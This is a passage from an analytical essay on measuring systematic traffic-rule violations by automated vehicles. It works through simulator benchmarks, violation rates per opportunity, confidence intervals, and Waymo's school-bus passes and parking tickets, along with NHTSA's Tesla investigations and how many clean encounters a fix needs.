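| Transfuser | 49.1 | 0 to 0.21 | 1.54 |
| LMDrive | 27.1 | Up to 2.89 | 0 |
| MILE | 10.0 | Up to 1.71 | 0.73 |

Transfuser had the best record at red lights and the worst at stop signs. Neither its second-place ranking nor its low rate of red-light violations would have revealed the problem at stop signs. It committed 1.54 stop-sign violations per kilometre, or about 2.3 on a 1.5 km route, enough on their own to cut its driving score by roughly 40%. It still came second because MILE and LMDrive lost even more points for other reasons.

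Town05 Long has only ten routes, about 15 km in total, so Transfuser's rate is based on at most about 23 violations. LMDrive had no stop-sign violations, but it may have reached few stop signs, because its score and average penalty imply that it completed only around 30% of the distance.

A result for one class can also mislead if the test covers only part of the rule. Li and colleagues built a second set of tests in which a light turns yellow and the car must decide whether to stop. InterFuser handled every one of these correctly when it was already moving. A closer look showed that it also drove through lights that were plainly red. It had apparently passed the yellow-light tests because it ignored traffic lights altogether and driving on happened to be safe in those tests. A test of the school bus rule would likewise need to include some buses with their signals on and some with their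 signals off.

### Newer tests, sign by sign

Smirnova and colleagues went further in September 2026 by designing each test around one sign. They used a different simulator, MetaDrive, with road layouts from Moscow. In the routing tests, the forbidden road was the shortest way to the destination, so a system that simply took the shortest route would disobey the sign. A system passed only if it obeyed the sign and reached its destination.

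A planner is the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path and speed. Eight standard planners passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of the tests. CaRL had the highest conventional driving score of the eight and the lowest pass rate. It reached its destination in 73.7% of the tests but passed only 2.9%, so in about 71% it arrived after breaking the rule.

These planners had no explicit information about the signs, so their failure is not surprising, and their pass rates don't indicate how often commercial robotaxis break rules. Across nine planners, the eight standard ones and the specially trained one, a better driving score did not predict better obedience to signs (its rank correlation with the pass rate was −0.20). The collision rate was a much better predictor overall, with a correlation of −0.93, but it was almost useless for routing signs such as "no entry" (0.07). Five of the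 nine planners were variants of one simple car-following model, so the exact correlations deserve little weight.

The weakness was fixable. PlanT-2, one of the standard planners, went from 5.9% to 72.3% after training on examples of correct responses to the signs. When the researchers hid the identity of the signs from the trained version, it fell from 72.8% to 15.4% on a smaller sample, which confirms that it had learned to use them. The improvement was uneven, though:

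| Group of signs | PlanT-2 before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 29.8% | 96.2% |
| Obstacles | 0.7% | 90.8% |
| Routing | 1.1% | 58.4% |
| Priority | 5.8% | 57.2% |

In most of its remaining failures, the trained planner obeyed the sign but didn't reach its destination. This happened in 24.7% of the tests, and it broke the rule in only 3.4%. A pass rate that counts both as failures doesn't show how often the planner broke the rule.

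### The same effect outside driving

Medical image classifiers can hide a weak category in much the same way. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a system that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

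The classifier's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain (a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung) and 0.77 for patients without one. The classifier was therefore worst at finding patients who had not yet had that treatment, for whom an alert would matter most. The original labels recorded only whether the lung had collapsed, so finding the gap required labelling the drains too.

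The same arithmetic applies to safety tests that measure how often a language model refuses harmful requests. In a hypothetical test, a model refuses 970 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 97%. Fifty of the requests concern one subject, and the model answers 25 of them. It therefore fails half the time on that subject and about 0.5% of the time on everything else. The headline rate would still be 97% if the 30 failures were spread evenly across all subjects.

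## Counting violations per opportunity

A tally of violations in a well-defined class still needs a denominator. The most informative one is the number of opportunities to break the rule:

rate per opportunity = violations ÷ opportunities

Each class of violation needs its own denominator, because a car comes to a red light every few minutes but may go weeks without reaching a closed ramp. In this invented example, a fleet breaks each of three rules 50 times in 10 million miles.

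| Rule | Violations | Per million miles | Opportunities | Per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a red light | 50 | 5 | 5,000,000 | 0.001% |
| Stop for a school bus | 50 | 5 | 5,000 | 1% |
| Stay off a closed ramp | 50 | 5 | 100 | 50% |

The per-mile rates for the two violations are identical, even though the fleet almost never runs a red light and enters half the closed ramps it reaches. Per-mile rates also depend on where the cars drive. If the company added 10 million miles on freeways, where school buses rarely stop for children, its per-mile rate of passing stopped school buses would halve without any change in how the cars behave.

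Violations and opportunities need matching definitions. In its December 2025 letter to Waymo, NHTSA defined the violation broadly, as passing a bus that was preparing to load, loading, finishing or showing its stop arm. For the denominator, it asked how often each car had "encountered a stopped school bus", without mentioning signals. That wording includes buses waiting at red lights. If three quarters of the buses counted were waiting at red lights, the calculated rate would be a quarter of the rate at buses where the rule applied.

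The November 2026 recall query concerns a narrower failure, in which a car slows or stops for a bus and then passes it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A rate for that failure should exclude encounters in which the car never slowed.

Duplicate reports can inflate the numerator. NHTSA told Waymo to count every report of an incident separately, so a pass that led to a complaint, a field report and a citation would add three to the totals. That makes sense for an inventory of documents, but the pass should count only once in a violation rate.

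### Intervals for small counts

A rate based on a few violations is uncertain, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain. Waymo uses the Clopper–Pearson method for its crash reductions, and the same method suits violation rates. For x violations in n opportunities, the 95% interval has these limits:

- **lower limit**: the rate at which x or more violations would occur only 2.5% of the time
- **upper limit**: the rate at which x or fewer violations would occur only 2.5% of the time

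In a spreadsheet, these are BETA.INV(0.025, x, n − x + 1) and BETA.INV(0.975, x + 1, n − x). With no violations, the lower limit is zero.

| Violations | Opportunities | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 2 | 100 | 2% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 2% | 1.7% to 2.3% |

A clean record over a short period is weak evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet passes fewer than 1% of stopped buses, an evaluator needs about 300 encounters without a violation. If there is one violation, the evaluator needs about 470 encounters.

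The method assumes that encounters are independent and equally likely to produce a violation. Systematic violations often break these assumptions because they cluster where the triggering conditions arise. An evaluator learns less about the rest of the city from twenty violations on one awkward street than from twenty on different streets. One remedy is to resample the streets in the data at random, with replacement, a few thousand times and recalculate the rate each time. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval that allows for clustering by street, provided the data cover enough streets.

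### Miles, trips, hours and encounters

By mid-January 2026, Austin had recorded 24 illegal passes by Waymo's cars. Adding the six that news reports gave for Atlanta makes 30. Over the 271.3 million rider-only miles Waymo had driven by June 2026, that is

30 ÷ 271.3 = 0.11 per million miles

or one pass every nine million miles. The 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.16, but chance is the least of this figure's problems. The incidents come from less than a year in two cities, while the mileage covers several years and five areas. The count is also incomplete. Atlanta's schools told Blad about nine violations, not six, and nobody was filming most of the buses that Waymo's cars met elsewhere.

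Using only Austin's mileage changes the rate far more than correcting the count does. Waymo had driven 10.7 million rider-only miles in Austin by the end of 2025. Dividing Austin's 24 passes by those miles gives about 2.2 per million, 20 times the combined figure. That rate is probably still too low for the period in question, because some of the miles were driven before the school year began.

Violations could also be counted per trip. Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee that the company had completed more than 20 million trips by the end of 2025 (Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*). Thirty passes would be 1.5 per million trips, though the passes and trips again cover different periods. Trips also leave out the driving between passengers. The car that passed a bus on East Oltorf Street in January 2026 was empty, so a per-trip rate would include its violation without including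 that stretch of driving.

Hours driven are a better denominator if they include only the times when school buses run. In its November 2025 letter, Austin ISD asked Waymo to stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., which is about 41 of the 168 hours in a school week. Counting only driving in those hours would exclude nights and weekends, but an hour downtown may still involve fewer school buses than an hour in a neighbourhood full of families.

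Encounters avoid these problems because they measure how often the rule actually applied. They are also the hardest to obtain.

### Austin's rate under two assumptions

At 1.5 a week, Waymo's first 19 passes of stopped buses in Austin would have taken about 12.7 weeks, which matches the dates of the recordings that FOX 7 Austin reported. The number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars encountered is missing, so both encounter figures in this table are assumptions.

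| Assumed encounters per week | Encounters in 12.7 weeks | Violations | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253 | 19 | 7.5% | 4.6% to 11.5% |
| 200 | 2,533 | 19 | 0.75% | 0.45% to 1.2% |

The intervals don't overlap, because each allows for chance in the number of violations but treats the number of encounters as known. Not knowing the number of encounters causes much more uncertainty here than chance does.

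Waymo has not published the actual number of encounters. The closest it has come is Peña's reference to "thousands" a week across the country. Austin accounted for about 6% of Waymo's published mileage up to the end of 2025 and about 10% of the miles added in the following six months. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000 and encounters were proportional to mileage, Austin would have had 120 to 900 a week, and 1.5 violations a week would be a rate of 0.17% to 1.25%.

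That estimate leans in Waymo's favour because Peña did not define an encounter. If the term covers every school bus that a car drives near, and only one in ten of those buses was stopped with its signals on, the number of relevant encounters in Austin falls to between 12 and 90 a week. The violation rate would then be between 1.7% and 12.5%.

Waymo may already have given NHTSA a better figure privately. In the separate investigation into the collision with a child in Santa Monica, NHTSA asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone. The space under that question is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

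### Estimating the number of opportunities

The company can search its vehicle logs for every time a car approached a stopped bus with its signals on and had room to stop. This is the most direct method, but it misses buses the software didn't recognise. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 buses, logs 900 of them and illegally passes nine of those 900, for a rate of 1%. If it also illegally passes 30 of the 100 buses it didn't log, the true rate is 3.9%.

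A second source can reveal how many encounters the log missed. If a district's buses recorded their own meetings with the same cars, an evaluator could match the two lists and estimate the total:

total encounters ≈ (encounters in the log × encounters in the bus records) ÷ encounters in both

With 900 encounters in the log, 500 in the bus records and 450 in both, the estimate is 1,000. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two sources miss encounters independently. If heavy rain, for example, made both sources miss the same buses, the estimate would be too low.

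**Bus routes.** A school district knows where and when its buses stop. Combined with data on Waymo's traffic, this gives a rough number of encounters without any access to the cars' logs:

encounters = bus stops made × Waymo cars per hour on the street × hours the signals are on

Suppose a district's buses make 2,000 stops a day on streets where a Waymo car passes once an hour on average, and the signals stay on for 30 seconds at each stop. That gives 2,000 × 1 × (30 ÷ 3,600), or about 17 encounters a day and 83 in a five-day week. These inputs are invented, but they show that 20 to 200 encounters a week is plausible. A more careful estimate would use separate traffic figures for each street and time of day, since buses and taxis are both busiest at certain hours.

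Austin's school buses already carry cameras, but the system automatically sends the vendor, BusPatrol, only clips that look like violations. BusPatrol's staff then filter the clips, and the district's police make the final decision, Pickford explained in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. A driver who stops correctly generates no clip, so the system counts violations without counting the opportunities for them.

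The district could fix this by keeping complete footage from a random sample of stops and counting every vehicle that approached the bus. A thousand stops with three vehicles each would give about 3,000 human encounters, enough for a useful human violation rate. But if one vehicle in 300 belonged to Waymo, the sample would include only about ten Waymo cars. Random camera samples are therefore better for measuring human drivers, and vehicle logs are better for measuring the fleet.

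### Uneven detection

Nobody catches every violation or records every opportunity, so the measured rate depends on the detection of both:

measured rate = true rate × (share of violations found ÷ share of opportunities found)

If a company logs 90% of its encounters with buses but learns only of the 10% of violations that lead to citations, its measured violation rate will be one ninth of the true rate.

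Austin's school buses show how much the number of detected violations depends on cameras. In spring 2025, about 300 of the district's 551 buses had stop-arm cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *All Austin ISD buses will have stop-arm cameras for 2025-26 school year*. The district then moved to a new vendor and equipped the whole fleet. BusPatrol's *How Austin ISD Gained Greater Visibility into Dangerous Driving Around School Buses* reports that the previous system detected 0.17 violations per bus per day and the new one 0.37, on the same buses and with the same police enforcement. BusPatrol sells the new system, so it has an interest in the comparison, but it acknowledges that the increase doesn't mean driving got worse.

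Taken together, the two changes would have a large effect:

(300 ÷ 551) × (0.17 ÷ 0.37) ≈ 0.25

If the violations were spread evenly over the buses, Austin's old cameras would have recorded about six Waymo passes instead of 24, with no change in how the cars drove. A city with few cameras could therefore appear to have a quarter of Austin's problem, or none, even if Waymo's cars behave the same way there.

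Reports from bus drivers are even less reliable, since Austin's drivers had reported none of the Waymo passes. But once a district is looking for a particular company's distinctive cars, it may catch a larger share of their violations than of other drivers', which would make the fleet look worse in comparison.

### How often human drivers pass stopped buses

The main US source is an annual one-day count by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services (NASDPTS). NASDPTS resolved to start the count in 2010, according to its *National Stop Arm Violation Count*. In the latest count, 101,334 school bus drivers reported 56,024 illegal passes, or 0.55 per bus, according to School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026). About 26% of the country's school bus drivers took part. If they are typical, scaling up to all buses and a 180-day school year gives 38.4 million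 illegal passes a year.

The rate of passes per bus was the lowest since the surveys began, down from 0.88 in 2012 and 0.68 in 2024. But 3.45% of passes were on the right-hand side, the highest share so far. Children get on and off on that side, so these passes should be labeled separately in any comparison with an automated fleet.

A national average would be a poor benchmark for Austin because rates differ so much between states. In Texas, 6,699 bus drivers reported 8,583 passes on one day in April 2024, or 1.3 per bus, according to TexEdNews' *Survey*. In Washington State, 3,419 drivers reported 960 passes in 2026, or 0.28 per bus, according to OSPI's *School Buses Are Back*. Some of the difference may come from road layouts and state laws, and some from which drivers choose to take part.

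None of these figures is a rate per opportunity. Under the instructions in the Iowa Department of Education's *2025 School Bus Driver Survey* (2025), bus drivers fill in one row for each illegal pass and don't record the vehicles that stopped. A busy road can therefore produce many illegal passes per bus even if nearly everyone obeys the law.

To convert passes per bus into a human violation rate, an evaluator needs to know how many vehicles meet each stopped bus in a day. The next table uses two guesses for this number, 50 and 200.

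| Source | Passes per bus per day | Rate at 50 vehicles | Rate at 200 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas survey, 2024 | 1.28 | 2.6% | 0.64% |
| National survey, 2026 | 0.55 | 1.1% | 0.28% |
| BusPatrol detections in Austin | 0.37 | 0.74% | 0.19% |
| Washington survey, 2026 | 0.28 | 0.56% | 0.14% |
| Austin citations, 2025–26 | 0.15 | 0.30% | 0.08% |

The last row is the roughly 7,000 citations that Austin had issued by mid-January, divided by 519 buses and about 90 school days. That rate is less than half of BusPatrol's figure for the same city. BusPatrol may count detections that the police later reject, or the two figures may cover different months. Citations are the better comparison for Waymo, because its 24 violations went through the same review.

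### Austin's figure for repeat offenders

Pickford conceded that 24 violations among more than 7,000 seem like "a small drop in the bucket". But he said about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo kept getting more.

The district has not published the records behind the 98%, but other figures also suggest that few motorists reoffend. *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses*, a commentary in School Transportation News, puts the share of reoffenders at 1%, and BusPatrol claims that over 90% of motorists don't get a second ticket. The figures could all be correct if they cover different places and periods.

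Chance alone would produce a low repeat rate. Suppose that 500,000 vehicles use Austin's roads (an assumed number) and that 7,000 citations are spread among them at random. About 0.7% of the cited owners would get a second citation, even if the first had no effect on them. The reported 2% is higher, which suggests that some people pass buses more often than others. The 2% rate doesn't show that fines changed anyone's behaviour, or that human drivers rarely pass buses.

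The comparison also treats Waymo's whole fleet as one person. The fleet drove about 10 million miles in Austin in 2025, as much as 850 people driving 12,000 miles each. If 24 violations were spread randomly among 850 people, probably no one would have more than one. Waymo's repeated violations therefore don't show that its cars passed buses more often than people did. Pickford's argument is stronger as a point about learning. A person who gets a $300 fine can decide to be more careful, but Waymo's cars could not correct a shared fault until the company changed the software.

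### Waymo's claim to outperform human drivers

Waymo has expressed confidence that its cars outperform human drivers around school buses, at least since the November update. In January 2026, a spokesperson more cautiously told FOX 7 Austin that Waymo was "invested in demonstrating" performance that exceeds human driving.

Five human drivers also passed the bus in the East Oltorf Street case, a reminder that human driving is a low standard for comparison. But the case can't provide a human violation rate. The NTSB investigated this one bus stop because a Waymo car had passed there, and the preliminary report doesn't give the number of other drivers who stopped and waited. The single Waymo car can't provide a rate for the fleet either.

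Austin's citations allow a better test. The same cameras and police reviewers covered both groups, so gaps in detection should largely cancel out:

relative rate = Waymo's share of violations ÷ Waymo's share of encounters

Waymo had 24 of about 7,000 violations, or 0.34%. Its cars had a lower violation rate than other drivers only if they made up more than one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Their rate would be about a third of everyone else's if they were one in 100 of those vehicles, and more than three times everyone else's if they were one in 1,000. Allowing for chance in the count of 24, the break-even point could be anywhere from one in 200 to one in 455.

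Nobody has published Waymo's share, but the earlier assumptions allow a rough estimate. If each of Austin's 519 buses met 50 to 200 vehicles a day, Waymo's cars would have needed to meet about 450 to 1,800 stopped buses a week to match human drivers. Under the generous reading of Peña's "thousands", they met 120 to 900 a week in Austin. The ranges overlap, but Waymo's cars probably did worse than human drivers over these five months unless the true number was near the top of the 120 to 900 range.

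However, Waymo's claim was about the updated cars, and most of the 24 violations happened before the update was complete. Austin recorded about five passes between the end of the update and mid-January, in roughly six weeks of school. That is a rate of 0.42% at 200 encounters a week (interval 0.14% to 0.97%), or 4.2% at 20 a week (interval 1.4% to 9.5%). By the same method as before, Waymo's rate would match that of human drivers at about 280 to 1,100 encounters a week. Waymo's claim could therefore be true for this period, but the public figures don't support the company's confidence in it.

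The absence of collisions in these incidents doesn't distinguish Waymo's cars from human drivers, who also almost never hit a child when they pass a stopped school bus. Vehicles other than the bus struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, according to NHTSA figures quoted by FOX 7 Austin. At roughly 40 million illegal passes a year, that is about one death for every 11 million passes. Injuries are more common than deaths, but a driver could still expect to pass 30 stopped buses without hitting anyone.

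## Testing for a shared cause and checking the fix

A rate per opportunity shows how often a fleet breaks a rule but not why. The cause matters because one software update can remove a fault that every car shares, while unrelated mistakes may each need a separate correction. It also matters for predicting future violations, because scattered errors will probably continue at about the same rate, but violations from a shared fault can multiply when the fleet more often encounters the conditions that trigger it.

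### Signs of a shared cause

| Sign | How to check it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Same trigger | Compare the violation rate with and without the suspected condition | The condition coincides with another, as rain does with poor light |
| Same place | Compare the rate there with the rate at similar places | A camera or a diligent police officer |
| Same software version | Compare cars on different releases over the same weeks | The release arrived with a new city or a new school year |
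| Recurrence in replay | Run the recorded scene again, then change one element at a time | The replay leaves out something that mattered |
| Cause in the design | Find the instruction, setting or training data behind the behaviour | Engineers settled on a plausible cause without testing it |

The first three signs have to be measured as rates rather than counts. If 80% of a fleet's violations happen in daylight, that means little when the cars also do 80% of their driving then.

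Replay is a more direct test. A driverless car records what its sensors detect, and the developers can run the software on that recording again. Suppose the software decides to pass the stopped bus in 18 of 20 replays. The developers can delete the car waiting behind, move the bus half a metre or go back to an older release, and see which change stops the violation. If the software passes the bus in only one replay out of 20, the original event probably depended on a rare coincidence of timing. The other road users in a recording can't react once the simulated car starts to drive differently, so for anything beyond the first few seconds, the developers need a simulator in which other road users respond to the car.

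Outsiders usually can't run such replays, but they can ask for the results. They can also return to the same place at the same time of day and see whether other cars in the fleet make the same mistake.

A cause in the design is the strongest sign that violations are systematic, because it lets us predict where the next one will occur. Waymo traced its recalled school bus fault to features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. If that explanation is right, violations should occur when a car is already yielding to a bus, which others could check. If the engineers switch those features off and the recorded failures persist, they have found the wrong cause. If some violations don't fit the explanation, as with the Austin cars that never stopped, there is probably a second cause.

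### Clusters that arise by chance

An evaluator who looks for patterns in enough places will find some that mean nothing. Suppose the evaluator tests 40 violation classes for a link with the newest software release, and accepts any pattern that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Even if the release changed nothing, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

The usual protection against false positives is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, the threshold becomes 0.125%. In an invented example, each class has 12 violations, and cars on the new release account for a fifth of the encounters.

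| Violations on the new release | Probability by chance | Passes the 0.125% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 or more | 7% | No |
| 9 of 12 or more | 0.006% | Yes |

Five of 12 is twice the expected share, but in 40 classes of this size, about three would show a pattern at least that strong by chance.

Clusters on a map can mislead in the same way. If 30 violations fall at random on 200 equally busy intersections, the chance that at least one intersection has two or more is about 90%. The chance is about 9% for three or more, and less than 1 in 10,000 for five or more. Real intersections are not equally busy, so random clusters are more common than this.

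The best safeguard against chance patterns is fresh data, where they usually don't recur. An evaluator who notices in the spring that violations cluster on wet evenings can write that down and check whether the autumn's violations do the same, as they should if the trigger is real.

### Parking tickets in Austin and San Francisco

Parking tickets are a good test of these signs because cities record the type and address of each one. In Austin, Waymo's cars received 83 tickets totaling $9,325 from the service's start in 2024 to July 2026. According to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo’s 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*, which draws on city records that the Wall Street Journal obtained, 64 of the tickets were for stopping in tow-away zones. Thirteen were for unpaid meters and nine for double parking. These add up to 86, so either some tickets list two violations or one of the figures is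 slightly off.

The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* argues that the 64 tow-away-zone tickets, 77% of the total, suggest "a system-level bug". That share alone doesn't establish a shared cause. Police may ticket cars more readily in tow-away zones than elsewhere, and nobody has published the same breakdown for human taxi drivers in Austin. "Tow-away zone" is also a legal category that could cover many streets and several reasons for stopping.

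Waymo's own explanation is better evidence of a shared cause. The company said most of its parking violations happen when a rider gets out, The Washington Times (2025) reported. It said a car will typically stop in a restricted zone if the only alternatives are a busy road or a spot far from the passenger's destination. If this is right, the violations result from Waymo's design rather than a bug. They are still systematic, because the cars will make the same trade-off and commit the same violation whenever a passenger wants to get out on such a street.

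San Francisco has far more tickets. Gazetteer SF gives totals by year, which allow a rough weekly rate.

| Period | Tickets | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 11 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 |
| January to mid-July 2026 | 4,131 | about 145 |

The number of tickets per week rose by about 80% from 2025 to 2026, but the fleet grew too. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area in August 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. Each car therefore got roughly one ticket every ten weeks in 2025 and one every eight weeks in 2026, so the larger fleet probably explains most of the increase. It would be better to divide tickets by the number of times a car stopped for a passenger, but the city's records don't contain that number.

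The tickets also cluster by place. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, lists 577 at 85 North Point Street, near the tourist attractions of Pier 39, and 369 two blocks away at 150 Beach Street. Two addresses therefore account for 11% of the 8,309 tickets. Chance can't produce a cluster that large, but three ordinary explanations could:

- many passengers get in and out there
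- parking officers patrol there often
- Waymo's map treats an illegal spot as an acceptable place to stop

Only the last is a fault in the software. An evaluator could tell them apart by calculating tickets per passenger stop and comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven taxis at the same kerb. If the map were the cause, Waymo could remove those two spots and the tickets there should stop almost at once.

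The pattern by ticket type is weaker than in Austin. The largest category, stopping in transit zones, has 2,038 tickets, about a quarter of the total. Herger blames the city more than the company, arguing that legal spaces near passengers' destinations are almost impossible to find. That may well be true, but it still supports a shared cause, because every car faces the same shortage and responds to it in the same way.

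Most of these violations are less serious than passing a school bus, but some cause harm. San Francisco's transport agency calculated that its transit workers lost more than two hours of service time in 2024 because of Waymo cars' illegal parking and collisions with transit vehicles. In January 2025, police in Austin had a Waymo car towed after it stopped partly across an active railway crossing. Recording that stop only as a parking violation would treat it as no more serious than an unpaid meter.

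### Tesla's rolling stops

Statistics matter little when the cause of the violations is already known, as it was in Tesla's 2022 recall. Tesla had programmed its driver-supervised system to roll through stop signs, so nobody had to search for clusters of violations. The remedy was an update that disabled this behavior, and anyone with an affected car could check the result at a few stop signs. If a car still rolled through after the update, some other fault had to be responsible.

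Modern driving software makes such cases rarer. When a neural network learns to drive from examples, no line of code makes the car roll through a stop sign, so investigators have to work backwards from the incidents.

### Red lights and wrong-way driving

NHTSA is attempting this with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system. It opened preliminary evaluation PE25012 on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. The incidents fall mainly into two groups, with some overlap between the categories:

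| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports under the SGO | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some of the cars had stopped completely at the red light and then driven into the intersection. This failure is more specific than missing a red light, and it could have several causes, such as responding to the signal for a neighbouring lane.

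The strongest sign of a shared cause was that several incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the Maryland police and transport authority, NHTSA concluded that "the problem may be repeatable". A rough calculation supports this. If the 25 red-light reports were spread at random across about 300,000 US intersections with traffic lights (an assumed figure), the chance that at least two would share an intersection would be about 0.1%. The reports are not a random sample, though. A driver who commutes through Joppa might complain more than once, and local police who know of one incident are more likely to notice the next.

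According to NHTSA, Tesla has since taken action at this intersection, but the agency did not describe the action. A local fix, such as correcting the map for Joppa, could stop the incidents there but leave the software just as likely to misread similar lights in another state. The cluster, which is the best evidence of the cause, would then disappear from the record.

NHTSA's follow-up letter to Tesla of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), is a good model of how to look for a shared cause. The agency, which had 80 reports by then, asked for the FSD version, map version, coordinates and type of violation in each incident. For crashes, it also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including whether the car had perceived the signal correctly and whether its perception conflicted with the map. The answers would help show whether a car mistook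 a red light for green or detected the red and went anyway, which matters because the two failures need different repairs.

In its letter, NHTSA asked for the miles Tesla's customers drove each month with FSD engaged, but in its questions about exposure it did not ask how many red lights the cars encountered. With only the mileage, the agency can calculate violations per million miles and see whether that rate changed with a new release, but it can't calculate violations per red light encountered.

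Tesla's replies have been slow. In January 2026 the company told NHTSA that a keyword search had returned many irrelevant records, and that its staff still had 8,313 to review by hand at about 300 a day, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla also expected to process only ten relevant incidents a week for the detailed questions. In a second memo, dated 20 March, NHTSA extended the deadline for the crash timelines to 17 April. By early December 2026 the agency did not appear to have closed the investigation or upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the next stage.

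### School-zone speeding

The evidence on Tesla's driverless Robotaxis is much thinner. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that they exceed the posted limits in active school zones, and on 9 October it opened a file, DP26010, to consider the petition. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incidents, three of them from social media videos that the petitioner supplied, with no crashes or injuries. The agency estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles. It has 120 days to decide, until about 21 January 2027, according to Electrek's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

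Four incidents chosen because they showed speeding can't establish a rate. But all four involved speeding in school zones, which is a reason to look further. The software may not recognise when a school zone is active, or it may tend to exceed speed limits everywhere and the petitioner happened to film it near schools. Electrek notes that videos from the launch of Tesla's Austin service in June 2025 had already shown cars exceeding the limit.

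A tester could easily tell these explanations apart by riding through the same school zones many times, both when the lower limit applies and when it does not, and recording the car's speed with GPS. If the cars drive at 30 mph in both cases, they are not applying the school limit. If they exceed both limits by a similar margin, the problem is speeding in general. The tester would not need access to Tesla's data, but would need enough rides to cover several zones and any software changes.

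### How many clean encounters a fix needs

Once a company has released a fix, the question becomes how many encounters without a violation would show that it works. If a car breaks the rule with probability p each time, the chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred encounters without a violation therefore give an upper bound of about 3%. The earlier interval for 0 violations in 100 went up to 3.6% because that method splits the 5% evenly between the lower and upper limits.

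To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a company needs about 3,000 clean encounters. Every violation along the way raises the requirement:

| Violations after the fix | Upper bound | Encounters needed for under 1% | Encounters needed for under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ n | 780 | 7,800 |

Collecting 3,000 encounters with stopped buses would take 15 weeks at 200 a week, or almost three years at 20 a week. A single school district may therefore never be able to confirm on its own that a good fix works. Waymo, with thousands of encounters a week across the country, could collect that many in a week or two.

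The rule assumes that somebody would notice every violation. If people notice only one in ten, the bound is ten times higher, and 3,000 apparently clean encounters show only that the rate is below 1%.

The encounters also have to include the situation that triggers the fault. Suppose a fault occurs only when the car approaches a bus from a side street, which happens once in 50 encounters. Then 3,000 encounters without a violation include only about 60 relevant ones, and the violation rate in that situation could still be as high as 5%. For a rare trigger, replaying the original failures with the new software, varying them, and staging the situation on a test track is quicker. But a staged test can also miss the trigger. Waymo staged encounters between its cars and seven of Austin's buses in a parking lot in December 2025, and the cars continued to pass buses on the road afterwards.

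An evaluator should also check rules that the fix was not supposed to affect, because a correction can have side effects. The school bus fault began with a change to how the software predicts other road users.

### Austin before and after the update

Austin ISD had recorded 19 illegal passes when it wrote to Waymo on 20 November 2025. By mid-January 2026 it had recorded five more, for a total of 24. The two counts can't be compared directly because the second period was shorter and included two school holidays.

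| | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal passes | 19 | 5 |
| School weeks | 12.7 | about 6 |
| Passes per school week | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The weekly rate fell by 44%, but this could be due to chance. If nothing had changed and the 24 passes were spread at random over the 18.7 school weeks, an average of 7.7 would fall in the later period, and five or fewer would do so 17% of the time. The 95% interval for the change runs from an 84% fall to a 54% rise.

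Without the adjustment for holidays, the later period would be eight weeks long and the probability would drop to 5%. A careless analyst could present that as evidence that the update worked.

The result also depends on where the first period ends. Five of the 19 passes came after 5 November, while Waymo was still updating its cars. Leaving them out gives 14 passes in about 11 weeks, or 1.3 a week. The chance of seeing so few passes in the later period then rises to 29%.

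The numbers rule out a near-complete fix. If the update had cut the rate by 90%, Austin should have recorded about one pass in those six weeks, and the chance of five or more would have been roughly 0.2%.

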